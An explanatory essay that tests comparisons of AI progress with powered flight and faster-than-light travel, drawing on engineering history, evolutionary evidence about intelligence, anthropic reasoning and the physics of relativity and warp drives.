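# AI compared with powered flight and faster-than-light travel: telling an engineering gap from an unknown principle, and forecasting from it

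## The two comparisons and the distinctions needed to judge them

People who argue about when or whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive often compare it with powered flight or faster-than-light travel. The first comparison likens AI to powered flight before December 1903, when Wilbur and Orville Wright flew an engine-powered aeroplane. People had long known from birds that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and engines were getting lighter for their power. The second likens AI to faster-than-light travel, which anyone can describe but no improvement to existing aircraft brings closer.

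The flight comparison supports a dated forecast. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Daniel Kokotajlo imagines an optimist of the late 1800s who expects a flying machine within a few years of motors producing more power for their weight than bird muscle. A modern optimist using the same reasoning expects human-level AI within a few years of computers being able to train an artificial network as large as the human brain for the length of a human lifetime. This kind of forecast requires a trend in one quantity and the level it has to reach. Kokotajlo thinks the optimist was right about flight, but calls the precedent weak evidence about AI. AI researchers Hans Moravec and John McCarthy already disagreed in 1976 about whether the field mainly lacked computing power.

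The faster-than-light comparison supports a forecast that current methods will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with something like the full range of human abilities, and often that AGI will never arrive. In *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, Venkatesh Rao likened belief in AGI to a belief that better and better aeroplanes will at some point become "a time machine or hyperspace drive". If he is right, charts of AI progress are no more useful for predicting when AGI will arrive than charts of aircraft speeds are for predicting when the first starship will be built.

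Rodney Brooks, in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, accepts the flight comparison but still expects human-level intelligence to take a very long time. He thinks deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, did for AI what a good enough engine did for aeroplanes. But he compares reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which no winged aircraft can do because it takes rockets, which work on different principles. Brooks's claim is milder than Rao's in one respect, since people did reach the Moon.

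Three writers have drawn three different forecasts from much the same history of aviation. Their forecasts differ because they disagree about what AI lacks.

### Four situations

A technology that people want but do not have can be in one of four situations. All four are defined in terms of a principle, meaning the physical effect or way of working that makes a device possible, such as the lift produced by a wing moving through air.

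There are two kinds of engineering gap. The milder is a shortfall in a measurable quantity, where people already know how the device would work. George Cayley, the English squire who designed the fixed-wing aeroplane around 1800, faced this kind because the steam engines of his day weighed too much for the power they gave. The other is a missing method or design, where people know the principle but have no workable way of doing one of the jobs the device must do. Glider pilots of the 1890s had wings that held them up but no satisfactory way of controlling their gliders.

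A goal depends on an unknown principle when no one knows an effect or method that could achieve it, but nothing known forbids it. Nuclear power was in this situation in 1937, because no one had yet found a self-sustaining nuclear reaction that released more energy than it took to start. A goal is physically prohibited when a well-tested law rules it out, so achieving it would require the law to fail or have a loophole. The standard example is a perpetual motion machine, which would do work forever without an energy source.

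An engineering gap can be large. World of Weird Things' *how do you build the everything machine?* (2025) gives nuclear fusion as an example. Stars fuse atoms by crushing them together with their gravity. A reactor on Earth can't do that, so it has to heat its fuel to between 100 and 150 million degrees and keep it there for long periods. Engineers can heat the fuel but lack the materials and tools to keep it that hot. The work has taken decades, even though nobody doubts that fusion happens and specialists can say exactly what is wrong with their machines.

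The faster-than-light comparison tends to merge the claim that nobody knows how to do something with the claim that a law of nature forbids it. The first claim describes what people know at a given time, so a single discovery can make it false. Anyone who makes the second has to name the law and show that it covers the case. Faster-than-light travel fits both descriptions, since nobody has a route and relativity rules out the obvious ones. A writer who compares AI with it may therefore mean only that nobody has a route, while the reader takes this to mean that there can never be one. Rao names no law against AGI. He complains that aeroplanes do not turn into hyperspace drives however good they get, and that too much depends on the word "general". His complaint would be just as strong with a Moon rocket in place of the hyperspace drive, but the reader would then expect success by other means.

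In a 2012 *Q&A*, Stephen Wolfram guessed that AI would come gradually but that faster-than-light travel was "outright impossible in the way we currently think about it". The usual case against early AGI is that some necessary knowledge is missing. In a 2025 *New York Times* article, which Slashdot summarised under the title *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon*, many scientists held that reaching AGI would require a new idea beyond today's neural networks. The article said that this idea could arrive tomorrow, but that the industry would then need years to develop it. It therefore treats the missing idea as something people could discover, not something physics rules out.

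### Clarke's two failures

Arthur C. Clarke, in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), sorted mistaken verdicts of "impossible" along a similar line. In a failure of nerve, the relevant facts are available, but the forecaster will not accept the conclusion they support. Clarke's example is the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued that flight was impossible when, Clarke says, the basic facts of aeronautics were already in the writings of Cayley and others. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts but will not admit that a vital fact might remain undiscovered. For example, the philosopher Auguste Comte declared in 1835 that astronomers could never learn the chemistry of the stars. The spectroscope later let them identify chemical composition from light, and within half a century of Comte's death almost all of astronomy was astrophysics.

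In terms of the four situations, a failure of nerve means mistaking an engineering gap for an impossibility, and a failure of imagination means mistaking an unknown principle for an impossibility. Clarke's other example of failed imagination is Rutherford, who mocked talk of harnessing the energy in matter. The first nuclear chain reaction took place five years after Rutherford's death.

Clarke also imagines telling a scientist of about 1890 that two pieces of uranium 235, suddenly brought together, would release as much energy as burning ten thousand tons of coal. The scientist would have called this nonsense, because energy has to come from somewhere and there was no chemical reaction, battery, coiled spring, compressed gas or flywheel to supply it. The law was sound, and physicists still rely on it, but the scientist's list of energy sources was incomplete. Anyone who says that a law rules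 out some machine therefore has to defend both the law and the completeness of the list of possibilities they considered.

Clarke chose verdicts that turned out wrong and did not count the ones that held, so his famous rule that an elderly scientist who calls something impossible is "very probably wrong" is a warning and doesn't show how often such scientists are wrong. Nor does he help an optimist predict a date, since he thinks breakthroughs of this kind can never be anticipated. The phrase "all the basic facts" also overstates what was known about aeronautics in Newcomb's day. The principle of the wing was available to Newcomb, but a method of controlling it was not. NASA's history *The Achievement of Flight* says the Wrights worked out a means of control that no one before them had had the insight to tackle.

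Clarke's rough test for telling a new principle from better engineering is to imagine showing the finished machine to Archimedes, Leonardo, Galileo and Benjamin Franklin. The workmanship of a diesel engine or a helicopter would astonish them, but they would see how it worked. A nuclear reactor or a television set would baffle them. Clarke puts the electronic computer in the baffling group because of its electron beams and transistors, yet he also credits the mathematician Charles Babbage with having worked out the principles of automatic computing by 1819. Both judgements are fair, because the modern computer combines an old method, breaking a calculation into steps that a mechanism can carry out, with physical effects that no one in Babbage's time knew. Anyone asking whether the principle of a device was known may therefore have to specify which principle they mean.

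### Knowing how a thing works without knowing why

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called a device's way of working its operational principle. In a passage reproduced in Storylinx's *Saved By A Story-Teller* (2011), he explains that a machine's operational principles define its parts, their functions in the whole, and the purpose the machine serves. Beira's *Michael Polanyi and Technology* (2026) collects the passages of Polanyi's *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that develop the idea. Physics and chemistry can establish the conditions under which a machine will succeed and account for its breakdowns, but Polanyi holds that they cannot explain how it works or ought to work, because they do not describe purposes or functions. A new operational principle is an invention and can be patented, whereas a new fact about nature is a discovery and cannot.

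A device may therefore be physically possible long before anyone invents it. The materials for something like a modern hang glider were available thousands of years ago, as NASA points out, but people pictured flight as flapping.

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of technology, applied Polanyi's term to Cayley's aeroplane in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). A bird's wings provide both lift and propulsion, and earlier designers had tried to build wings that did the same. Cayley separated these functions, using a fixed wing for lift, another system for propulsion, and a tail for stability and control. His hand-launched glider of 1804, no more than a metre long, already had the layout of a modern aeroplane. He published the scheme in 1809, 94 years before the Wrights flew, and then turned to balloons and airships for four decades, most likely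 because he had no light engine.

Cayley had learned that a curved surface gives more lift and less drag than a flat one, but he had no theory of why. An adequate theory came after the aeroplane, and some experts resisted it. *Flying* magazine describes how Cambridge-trained mathematicians looked down on the engineer Frederick Lanchester's essentially correct account of lift, which depends on air circulating around the wing. Circulation could not start in the idealised fluid they used.

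Practice often comes before theory in this way. Nightingale (2014) notes in *What is Technology?* that steam engines were in wide use before thermodynamics, and that doctors used xenon as an anaesthetic in the 1950s, when nobody could say how consciousness was maintained or removed and chemists believed that xenon formed no compounds. In *What Engineers Know*, an interview in *Invention & Technology*, Vincenti said that one has to look hard for cases where the theory was well worked out before the practice. He had studied the Britannia Bridge of the 1840s, which carried trains across a strait in Wales inside two hollow iron beams with spans of 450 feet. Its engineers found by testing that the thin plates buckled under compression, a problem no one had studied, and they reached a solution by trial and error.

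The lack of a theory of intelligence is therefore poor evidence that AI lacks a principle, but it is also no evidence that AI has one. People can lack both, as did the men who jumped from medieval cathedral towers wearing home-made wings.

Polanyi also helps with the boundary between a design and a principle, which the four situations leave unclear. The Wrights controlled their aeroplane by deflecting its wing and tail surfaces, and that could be called either one. Polanyi thought that a considerable "logical gap" must separate an invention from what came before it, and noted that in doubtful cases the courts decide whether the gap is wide enough. Because these gaps can be of any width, some of the disagreement over whether AI needs "better methods" or "a new principle" is bound to be about words. A workable rule is to ask whether people in the field can say what job the missing piece has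 to do, and can show the rest of the device working without it. Gliders passed that test in 1900, but nuclear power failed it in 1935 because no one had found the reaction that would drive it.

### The AI terms

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, with connections of varying strength between them. Its behaviour comes from training, not from rules that programmers write by hand. During training, the network predicts something about each example, such as the next word of a text, and a procedure repeatedly makes small adjustments to the connection strengths to reduce the error. These strengths are the network's parameters, and the number of them is its size. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run an AI system.

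A scaling law is a measured regularity that links a network's error to its size, its data and its training compute. A common form is

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is training compute, $L$ is the error, $L_\infty$ is a floor that extra compute never gets below, and researchers fit $A$ and $\alpha$ to their measurements. Take $\alpha = 0.05$ as an illustration. Ten times the compute then removes about 11 percent of the error above the floor, and halving that error takes about a million times the compute. The returns are poor but regular, and the regularity is what tempts people to treat compute as AI's version of the power-to-weight ratio.

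A scaling law, though, predicts error only on the training task. The formula has no term for running a company or designing an experiment, so the link between training error and those abilities has to be established separately. Results beyond the training task have often been better than experts expected. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has written that it was once far from obvious that known methods, merely run on much faster computers and much bigger datasets, would work as well as they did on so many problems. That success favours reading AI's gap as a shortfall in a quantity, such as computing power or data, but it doesn't show how much would be enough.

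Forecasts of human-level AI, AGI and "transformative" AI are not interchangeable. Human-level AI means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. Writers who say AGI usually mean something close to this, but not always the same thing. Kokotajlo writes mainly about transformative AI, which in his view could include research tools that fall short of people in other ways.

The lack of a theory seldom stops engineers from building, but it makes forecasting harder here. In a column in Today in the Markets, a technology analyst argues that no one has a coherent model of what general intelligence is, or of why people have more of it than dogs, so no one can plot people and ChatGPT on one chart and predict when ChatGPT will catch up. Kokotajlo's optimist of the 1800s could at least plot motors and bird muscle on the same axis.

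## Check whether nature already does it: birds and brains

A first step in judging a comparison with flight or faster-than-light travel is to look for a working example. Such an example, natural or man-made, is usually called an existence proof because it shows that the thing is possible. Birds were one for heavier-than-air flight, and human brains are one for general intelligence. Faster-than-light travel has none, because nobody has observed an object or a message overtaking light in empty space.

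The lack of an example in nature doesn't make faster-than-light travel impossible. No animal evolved to fly to the Moon, but people got there. General intelligence, however, already exists in eight billion people, so anyone who compares AGI to a faster-than-light drive has to explain why they aren't evidence that AGI is possible.

### What a working example settles

Birds show that no physical law forbids heavier-than-air flight, since such a law would ground them too. Brains show the same for general intelligence only if they think by ordinary physical processes. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) sets out a version of the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically, and that if evolution can do that, people probably can too, before long. Readers who think that minds need something beyond matter will reject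 that premise. Everyone else has to accept that general intelligence is physically possible, but can still doubt that people will build it before long.

An existence proof doesn't show that anyone knows the principle. The Sun was proof that matter can give off energy on a scale no chemical fire could sustain, but nineteenth-century physicists didn't know what powered it, so it brought them no nearer to building a reactor. Engineers also can't always use nature's methods; they can't confine fusion fuel with gravity as a star does, for example. The brain's existence therefore doesn't settle whether AI's remaining gap is one of engineering or of principle.

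An example in nature also proves possible only what that example can do. George (2017), in *What Can the Brain Teach Us About Building Artificial Intelligence?*, calls the brain the only existence proof of AGI and takes it as assurance that people will someday build AGI. He denies that it proves anything about an intelligence of unlimited power, which he likens to a perpetual motion machine because it would need infinite computing power or infinite data. That is fair, but the range between human and unlimited intelligence is wide, and the brain doesn't show where in that range the limit lies.

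The opposite mistake is to treat the best natural example as a maximum, as Simon Newcomb did with the condor. Evolution doesn't reliably reach maxima. A trait only has to be good enough for its owner to survive and breed, as Wong, Baliga and Harvey (2026) explain in *Comparative Biologists and Aerospace Engineers*. A bird's wing has to suit nesting and courtship as well as flight, and it has to grow out of a forelimb because birds inherited a four-limbed body plan. Physics allows at least what an animal can do, and often more. Aeroplanes overtook birds in speed, range and load within a few decades.

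The example also leaves open how much energy a machine would need. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly twice the power of an LED bulb, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025). So 20 watts is enough for general intelligence in some arrangement of matter, though perhaps not in computer chips. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, which would run a brain for about 5,700 years. Whether that comparison is fair depends on whether the brain's total should include the energy used over the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped it.

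The computing power AI would need is just as hard to estimate from the example of the brain. Shulman and Bostrom give about 1,000 arithmetic operations per second for simulating one nerve cell very simply, 1.2 million for an electrically realistic model, and thousands of times more than that for a model that divides the cell into compartments. For the brain's 86 billion nerve cells, the total ranges from about 10<sup>14</sup> to more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, a difference of more than a million times.

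Artificial systems have been showing, one ability at a time, that chips can do things brains do. A program that beats the world champion at Go is also an existence proof, and it is more informative to engineers than a brain because people made it from parts they already had, although it proves only that chips are enough for Go.

### When nature has done it more than once

An ability with only one known example might depend on some peculiarity of the creature that has it, but several independent examples make that less likely. Powered flight evolved at least four times, first in insects and later in pterosaurs, birds and bats. *Postcranial heterochrony, modularity, integration and disparity in the prenatal ossification in bats* dates it to about 240 million years ago in pterosaurs, 140 million in birds and 60 million in bats. The true count may be higher, since *The squirrel barrier concept*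 cites fossil evidence that powered flight arose three times among the dinosaurs, once in the line leading to birds and twice among their relatives.

Bats fly without feathers and insects fly without bones, so flight requires neither. If birds were the only flying animals, people might wonder whether feathers were necessary.

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, made the same argument about minds. He described an octopus that found a lobster sealed in a corked fishbowl. After probing the bowl and returning to it several times, the octopus wrapped three tentacles around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulled. He also wrote that crows can take in up to seven objects at a glance without counting, while people manage three or four, and that birds do their harder learning with brain regions that mammals lack. He concluded that several cases of intelligence, like the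 several kinds of flying animal, should give people great confidence that they can build intelligence themselves.

Later biology has mostly strengthened his case about birds. Their brains have no neocortex, the six-layered sheet that does most of a mammal's complex thinking, and anatomists long thought bird behaviour was mainly reflex. Harvey Karten then found circuits in bird brains that resemble those of the neocortex, and inferred in 1969 that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles compared embryos and concluded that the circuits had evolved separately. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes studies published that February, in which researchers followed individual cell types through the developing brains of chickens, mice and geckos. The finished circuits looked much alike, but they formed at different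 times, in a different order and in different parts of the embryo, which favours separate origins, though some of the genetic controls and one broad class of nerve cell seem to come from the shared ancestor, which lived about 320 million years ago.

Octopuses are more distantly related to people, and their last common ancestor with us was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. *Time in mind* reports that their relatives the cuttlefish can remember the circumstances in which they learned something, although they have no hippocampus, the structure that supports such memories in mammals. Most cephalopods, the group that includes both, live short and largely solitary lives, so their abilities can't be a by-product of the complex societies that many clever birds and mammals live in.

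None of these animals does what people do, though. *Paleontological Tests* (Lineweaver, 2007), an astronomer's paper on extraterrestrial life, defines human-like intelligence as the ability to build a radio telescope, and by that measure it has appeared once. The paper also criticizes a chart that optimists like to show, in which brain size relative to body size rises for 200 million years. Humans have the largest relative brains, so a chart of that feature along the human line was bound to rise. A chart of relative nose length along the line leading to elephants would rise too, but it wouldn't show that evolution in general tends towards longer noses.

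He also doubts that the separate cases are independent. Animals that evolved eyes separately had shared some 3,500 million years of ancestry, which had already given them the proteins for detecting light, before evolving apart for roughly 500 million years. They were working, in his phrase, "in the same workshop, with the same tools". This is a serious objection to expecting intelligent aliens, who would share none of that ancestry. It is a weaker objection to the case for AI, because engineers don't have to reinvent the living cell. It matters for AI only if the shared inheritance includes something that artificial networks lack and need.

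That a trait evolved only once is also weaker evidence of difficulty than it looks. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, point out that earlier cases may have died out without leaving recognisable fossils, and that the first species to fill a niche may keep others out of it. Humans may have done this by dominating their niche and driving rival lineages to extinction. Anthropologists still argue over whether the Neanderthals were one of them.

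In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, Barton and Barrett (2025) object that researchers count cases of intelligence by listing human abilities and looking for them in other species. If crows are "feathered apes", they ask, why does nobody call people wingless crows? Their objection points to a difference between using birds as proof that flight is possible and using brains as proof that intelligence is. Anyone can check whether an animal stays in the air under its own power, but whether an octopus has less of the same thing a person has depends partly on how that thing is defined.

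### We would be here either way

Even human intelligence, the one undisputed case, is poor evidence of how hard intelligence is to produce. Shulman and Bostrom imagine two universes. In one, simple designs for intelligence are easy to find, and most planets with life evolve human-level minds. In the other, evolution needs so much luck that only one living planet in 10<sup>1000</sup> succeeds. In either universe, anyone who asks how hard this is lives on a planet where such minds evolved. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some situations contain anyone to observe them.

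Bayes' rule for updating odds makes the point exact. For some piece of evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(\text{easy}\mid E)}{P(\text{hard}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{easy})}{P(\text{hard})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{easy})}{P(E\mid\text{hard})}$$

If $E$ is "intelligence evolved on my planet", every observer in both universes finds it true, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. But $E$ could be something our existence didn't require, such as echolocation in bats. Suppose we initially think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1 percent or on 100 percent of planets like ours. Finding it here makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. People would also have evolved without crow or octopus intelligence, so these are better evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve than our own intelligence is.

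That calculation relies on the Self-Sampling Assumption, under which you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in some group. Some philosophers add the Self-Indication Assumption, under which your existence is evidence for theories with more observers. For example, a fair coin toss creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under self-sampling alone, the chance of heads is 100/101, because everyone would be in such a room after heads but only one person in a hundred would be after tails. Adding self-indication makes tails 100 times likelier to begin with, because it creates 100 times as many people, so the two effects cancel and the odds are even.

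Applied to evolution, the self-indication assumption favours a universe where intelligence evolves easily by a factor of about 10<sup>1000</sup>, which would outweigh any fossil evidence to the contrary. Shulman and Bostrom note that it has other consequences many people find hard to accept. For example, anyone who gives even the slightest chance to there being infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain that there are. A reader who distrusts such a strong principle has to rely on the evidence from animals instead.

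The animals are evidence against any great difficulty in evolving from the first nervous systems to the brains of crows and elephants. In his slides on the same subject, Shulman says this leaves three possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve easily. There may be one very hard step from the level of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus to ours. Or the animals' wormlike ancestor may, by luck, have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend, which all its descendants inherited. Nervous systems appear to have evolved only once.

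Timing narrows things a little further. Call an evolutionary innovation a hard step if it would take, on average, longer than its planet stays habitable. The chance of completing $n$ such steps in time $t$ grows roughly as $t^n$. If Earth has used 4.4 billion of its 5.5 billion habitable years, the share of successful planets that would have finished this early is

$$\left(\frac{4.4}{5.5}\right)^{n}$$

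The probability is 21 percent for seven steps and about two in ten billion for a hundred. Our intelligence therefore can't have needed hundreds of lucky breaks, and at most one could have happened in the six million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees.

Even one hard step could make the evolution of intelligence very unlikely, however. The economist Robin Hanson compares evolution to someone who has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and supposes we hear only about the successes. In those successes, each hard lock takes about the same time, perhaps a quarter of an hour, even if one would normally take a million years. We can use the evolutionary record to estimate the maximum number of hard steps, but not how hard any of them was.

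The physicist Brandon Carter drew a gloomier conclusion from the same dates in 1983. He saw no reason why evolution should take about as long to produce observers as a star lasts. If it usually took much less time, we should have appeared on a younger Earth, so it probably takes much longer, which would make intelligence a fluke. Mills and colleagues reply that Earth's surface may have become fit for complex animals only late, for instance after photosynthesis had added enough oxygen to the air. In that case, our late arrival doesn't imply that intelligence was improbable. They present this as a testable alternative and don't claim to have refuted Carter.

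If intelligence did evolve easily, engineers might obtain it by rerunning evolution on computers. But Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second, when the fastest supercomputer performed 10<sup>16</sup>. Engineers could skip much of what evolution did, such as inventing metabolism, but nobody could say whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10<sup>5</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup>. AI developers instead train their networks directly, which raises the question of how much of nature's design they need to copy.

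### Whether engineers have to copy it

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, says the quest for artificial flight succeeded when the Wright brothers and others stopped imitating birds and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics. Kenneth Ford and Patrick Hayes used the same history to argue against the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether its conversation passes for a person's. They thought imitating people had misdirected AI, as imitating birds had misdirected early aviation. The Wrights studied lift, stability and turning, and the laws they relied on hold for any wing, natural or artificial.

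The history of flight supports the claim that a machine can do what an animal does without doing it in the same way. It doesn't show that AI has found its equivalent of the fixed wing. Ford and Hayes also assume that there are general laws of thought for AI to discover, as there were laws of lift for aviation. They may be right, but the comparison with flight can't establish that.

George replies that the idea of flight without flapping came from birds, from watching eagles soar on rising air. He reproduces a comic strip in which a flight researcher who ignores birds writes down a goal for flight, optimises for it, and invents the catapult. A catapult sends things through the air, but no improvement will make it fly. In the same way, a method can succeed on a narrow measure without using the principle that matters. Whether deep learning is like the catapult depends on evidence about deep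 learning. George's evidence in 2017 was a program that played the video game *Breakout* at a "human level" until someone changed the brightness of the picture. That was a fair criticism of a system trained on one game, but we can't apply it to later systems without testing them.

*Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) makes two replies to the saying that engineers don't study birds to build better planes. One is that aviation's pioneers did study birds. Otto Lilienthal, the German glider pilot, wrote a book on bird flight as the basis of aviation. This corrects the textbook's story, but it doesn't show whether AI is feasible or what it lacks.

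Their other reply is that aircraft designers never set out to match birds, whereas many AI researchers do want to match people. Engineers who wanted a machine that could fly through dense foliage and settle gently on a branch would have to study how birds do it. The example still holds up, since Wong and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that aircraft have trouble matching the fast, precise control that flying animals show routinely. Aeroplanes outdid birds on the measures that passengers and armies pay for, but have not matched other bird abilities in more than a century. The same could happen with AI, so a forecaster who says that machines will "match the brain" should say which abilities they mean.

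Zador and colleagues went further and argued that most of the work in building general AI is matching the perception and movement of animals, after which human-level thought would be a fairly small step. Since then, AI has largely developed in the opposite order, with machines getting much further in language and mathematics than in handling objects. That counts against their ordering, but it doesn't show that language and mathematics are enough for everything else.

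Neural networks copy the brain in some ways and depart from it in others. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts started the approach in 1943 by treating the nerve cell as a switch that is either on or off. The science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that this is "complete rubbish" as an account of nervous systems. A modern network needs five to eight layers of artificial units to reproduce the behaviour of one real nerve cell. The transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, departs further from the brain. *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, published in The Transmitter, says that a transformer lacks the brain's feedback connections and has no internal sense of time. The transformer's success shows that fluent language doesn't require those features, but neither the brain nor the transformer shows whether other abilities do.

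Anyone who wants to copy the brain has to work out which parts to copy. Flight feathers appeared before flight, so a feature of a flying animal may have first served another purpose. Srikanth Ramaswamy, who runs a neural circuits laboratory at Newcastle University, found in early work that artificial networks learned better when their units fired at different rates, as real nerve cells do. He also warns that adding too much biological detail uses more computing power and energy than the benefit justifies, and that researchers have yet to find the useful amount.

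## Check whether a law forbids it: faster-than-light travel and claimed limits on AI

When nature offers no working example of something, the next step is to ask whether a well-tested law rules it out. Relativity rules out pushing anything past the speed of light. Anyone who says AI faces the same kind of barrier needs a well-tested law that limits AI as relativity limits speed.

### Why no engine reaches the speed of light

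In special relativity, Albert Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time, an object of mass $m$ moving at speed $v$ has the energy

$$E=\frac{mc^2}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. For an object at rest the square root is 1 and the energy is $mc^2$. At 99 percent of light speed, the square root is about 0.141, so the energy is 7.1 times $mc^2$. At 99.99 percent, the square root is about 0.0141 and the energy is 71 times $mc^2$.

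For a craft with a mass of one tonne, $mc^2$ is about 25,000 terawatt-hours. Bringing it to 99 percent of light speed would take about 150,000 terawatt-hours, roughly five years of the world's electricity, even if the engine wasted nothing and the craft carried no fuel. Going from there to 99.99 percent would add only 1 percent to the speed but take about fifty more years of electricity. As $v$ approaches $c$, the square root approaches zero and the energy grows without limit. An engine can supply only a finite amount of energy, so it can't bring the craft to light speed.

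Physicists have tested this in particle accelerators. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva has given protons more than 7,000 times their rest energy, and they still travelled about three metres per second slower than light.

Cayley's steam engines were too heavy for their power by a finite factor, so lighter engines could make up the difference. No finite improvement is enough to reach light speed, and anyone who extends a curve of record speeds past $c$ is forecasting speeds for which the formula gives no answer.

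### Messages into the past

The energy formula only covers accelerating an object with mass to light speed. It leaves open a signal that has no mass, or something that was always faster than light. The objection to those is that, under relativity, they would let people send messages into their own past.

The reason is that when two people are in steady motion relative to each other, each finds that the other's clock runs slow. At 80 percent of light speed, each finds the other's clock running at 0.6 of the normal rate. Suppose Ann stays on Earth while Ben flies past at that speed, and they both set their clocks to zero as he passes. Suppose also that their radio signals arrive instantly. When Ann's clock reads five hours, she calls Ben. By her reckoning, his clock reads three hours when the call arrives. Ben answers at once. By his reckoning, Ann is the one moving, so her clock has run at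 0.6 of the rate of his and reads one hour and 48 minutes when his answer arrives. Ann therefore has the answer more than three hours before she calls, and she could decide not to call.

The signals don't have to be instantaneous. With Ben moving at 80 percent of light speed, any signal faster than twice the speed of light gives the same result. If the signal is only slightly faster than light, Ben has to fly faster. Signals at or below light speed never arrive before they were sent.

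The example assumes that Ben's radio works for him just as Ann's works for her. This follows from the principle on which Einstein founded the theory, that the laws of physics are the same for everyone in steady motion. A physicist who proposes faster-than-light signals has to give up that principle, accept messages into the past, or suppose that something always prevents such messages. In 1992 Stephen Hawking conjectured that the laws of physics do prevent them, but nobody has proved it.

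### The warp-drive loophole

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, has one loophole that physicists study seriously. *The warp drive* (Alcubierre, 1994) states the rule that nothing can travel *locally* faster than light, meaning that nothing overtakes a light ray next to it. But space itself can stretch at any rate. According to the theory of inflation, space in the very early universe stretched so fast that neighbouring regions separated at far more than the speed of light, though nothing in either region outran light.

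The physicist Miguel Alcubierre described a bubble around a ship, with space contracting in front of it and expanding behind it. *Putting the Warp into Warp Drive* (2008) explains that the ship is, in a classical sense, motionless inside the bubble while space moves around it. The crew would feel no acceleration, and their clocks would run at the same rate as clocks at home. A trip of distance $D$ would take about $2\sqrt{D/a}$, where $a$ is the bubble's acceleration, and nothing in the geometry limits $a$.

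The difficulty with Alcubierre's bubble is that it needs a wall with negative energy density, meaning less energy than empty space has. Physicists normally start with some matter and use Einstein's equations to find how it curves space and time. Alcubierre instead chose the curvature and calculated the matter that would produce it. Almost any geometry is a "solution" in this sense, but the matter it requires may not exist.

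Adding up Alcubierre's formula for the energy density gives a rough total. For a bubble of radius $R$ with a wall of thickness $\Delta$, the equivalent mass is about

$$M\approx-\frac{c^2}{G}\cdot\frac{(v/c)^2R^2}{12\,\Delta}$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant. A bubble 100 metres in radius with a wall one metre thick, moving at the speed of light, would need about minus 10<sup>30</sup> kilograms, or more than half the mass of the Sun with a minus sign. Doubling the speed quadruples the total.

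Quantum theory does allow some negative energy. In the Casimir effect, the space between two metal plates placed very close together has slightly less energy than empty space. Alcubierre thought this left his idea possible, but quantum theory also appears to limit how much negative energy can exist and for how long. In 1997 Michael Pfenning and Larry Ford applied such limits to the bubble and found that its wall could be no more than a few hundred Planck lengths thick. The Planck length is about 10<sup>-35</sup> metres. A bubble with a wall that thin would need negative energy equivalent to more than 10<sup>62</sup> kilograms, billions of times the mass of all the ordinary matter in the visible universe. In 1999 Chris Van den Broeck cut the total to a few solar masses with a design that fits a large interior inside a tiny outer surface, but nobody knows how to produce even a gram's worth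 of negative energy.

### Positive-energy designs, 2021 to 2026

Physicists describe ordinary matter with assumptions called energy conditions. The weak condition requires that no observer, however fast they move, measures a negative energy density. The null condition is a less demanding version for light rays. General relativity would survive if some of these assumptions failed, and the strong condition already conflicts with the standard explanation of why the universe's expansion is accelerating. So a design that violates an energy condition faces a serious objection, but a weaker one than a design that breaks relativity.

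Since 2021 several physicists have announced warp drives with positive energy. Erik Lentz proposed one that would go faster than light, the subject of *Hyper-Fast Positive Energy Warp Drives* (2022). According to Le's (2026) review in *Observer-robust energy condition verification for warp drive spacetimes*, later analyses found that Lentz's design violates both the null and weak energy conditions.

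Claims like these can be wrong because a design can have positive energy density for one set of observers and negative energy density for others moving through the same wall at a different speed. Le tested four designs, including Alcubierre's and the one in *A warp drive with predominantly positive invariant energy density* (2025). The test covered every possible direction of a light ray and used arithmetic that tracks rounding errors. Le found that all four bubble walls violate the null condition. In the 2025 design, the usual check with a single set of observers missed about 73 percent of the sampled violations of the weak condition.

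The more credible positive-energy designs travel slower than light. In 2024 Jared Fuchs and colleagues described a shell of matter with positive energy that moves at a constant speed below $c$. Other physicists doubt that the matter the team assumed is consistent with the geometry it calculated.

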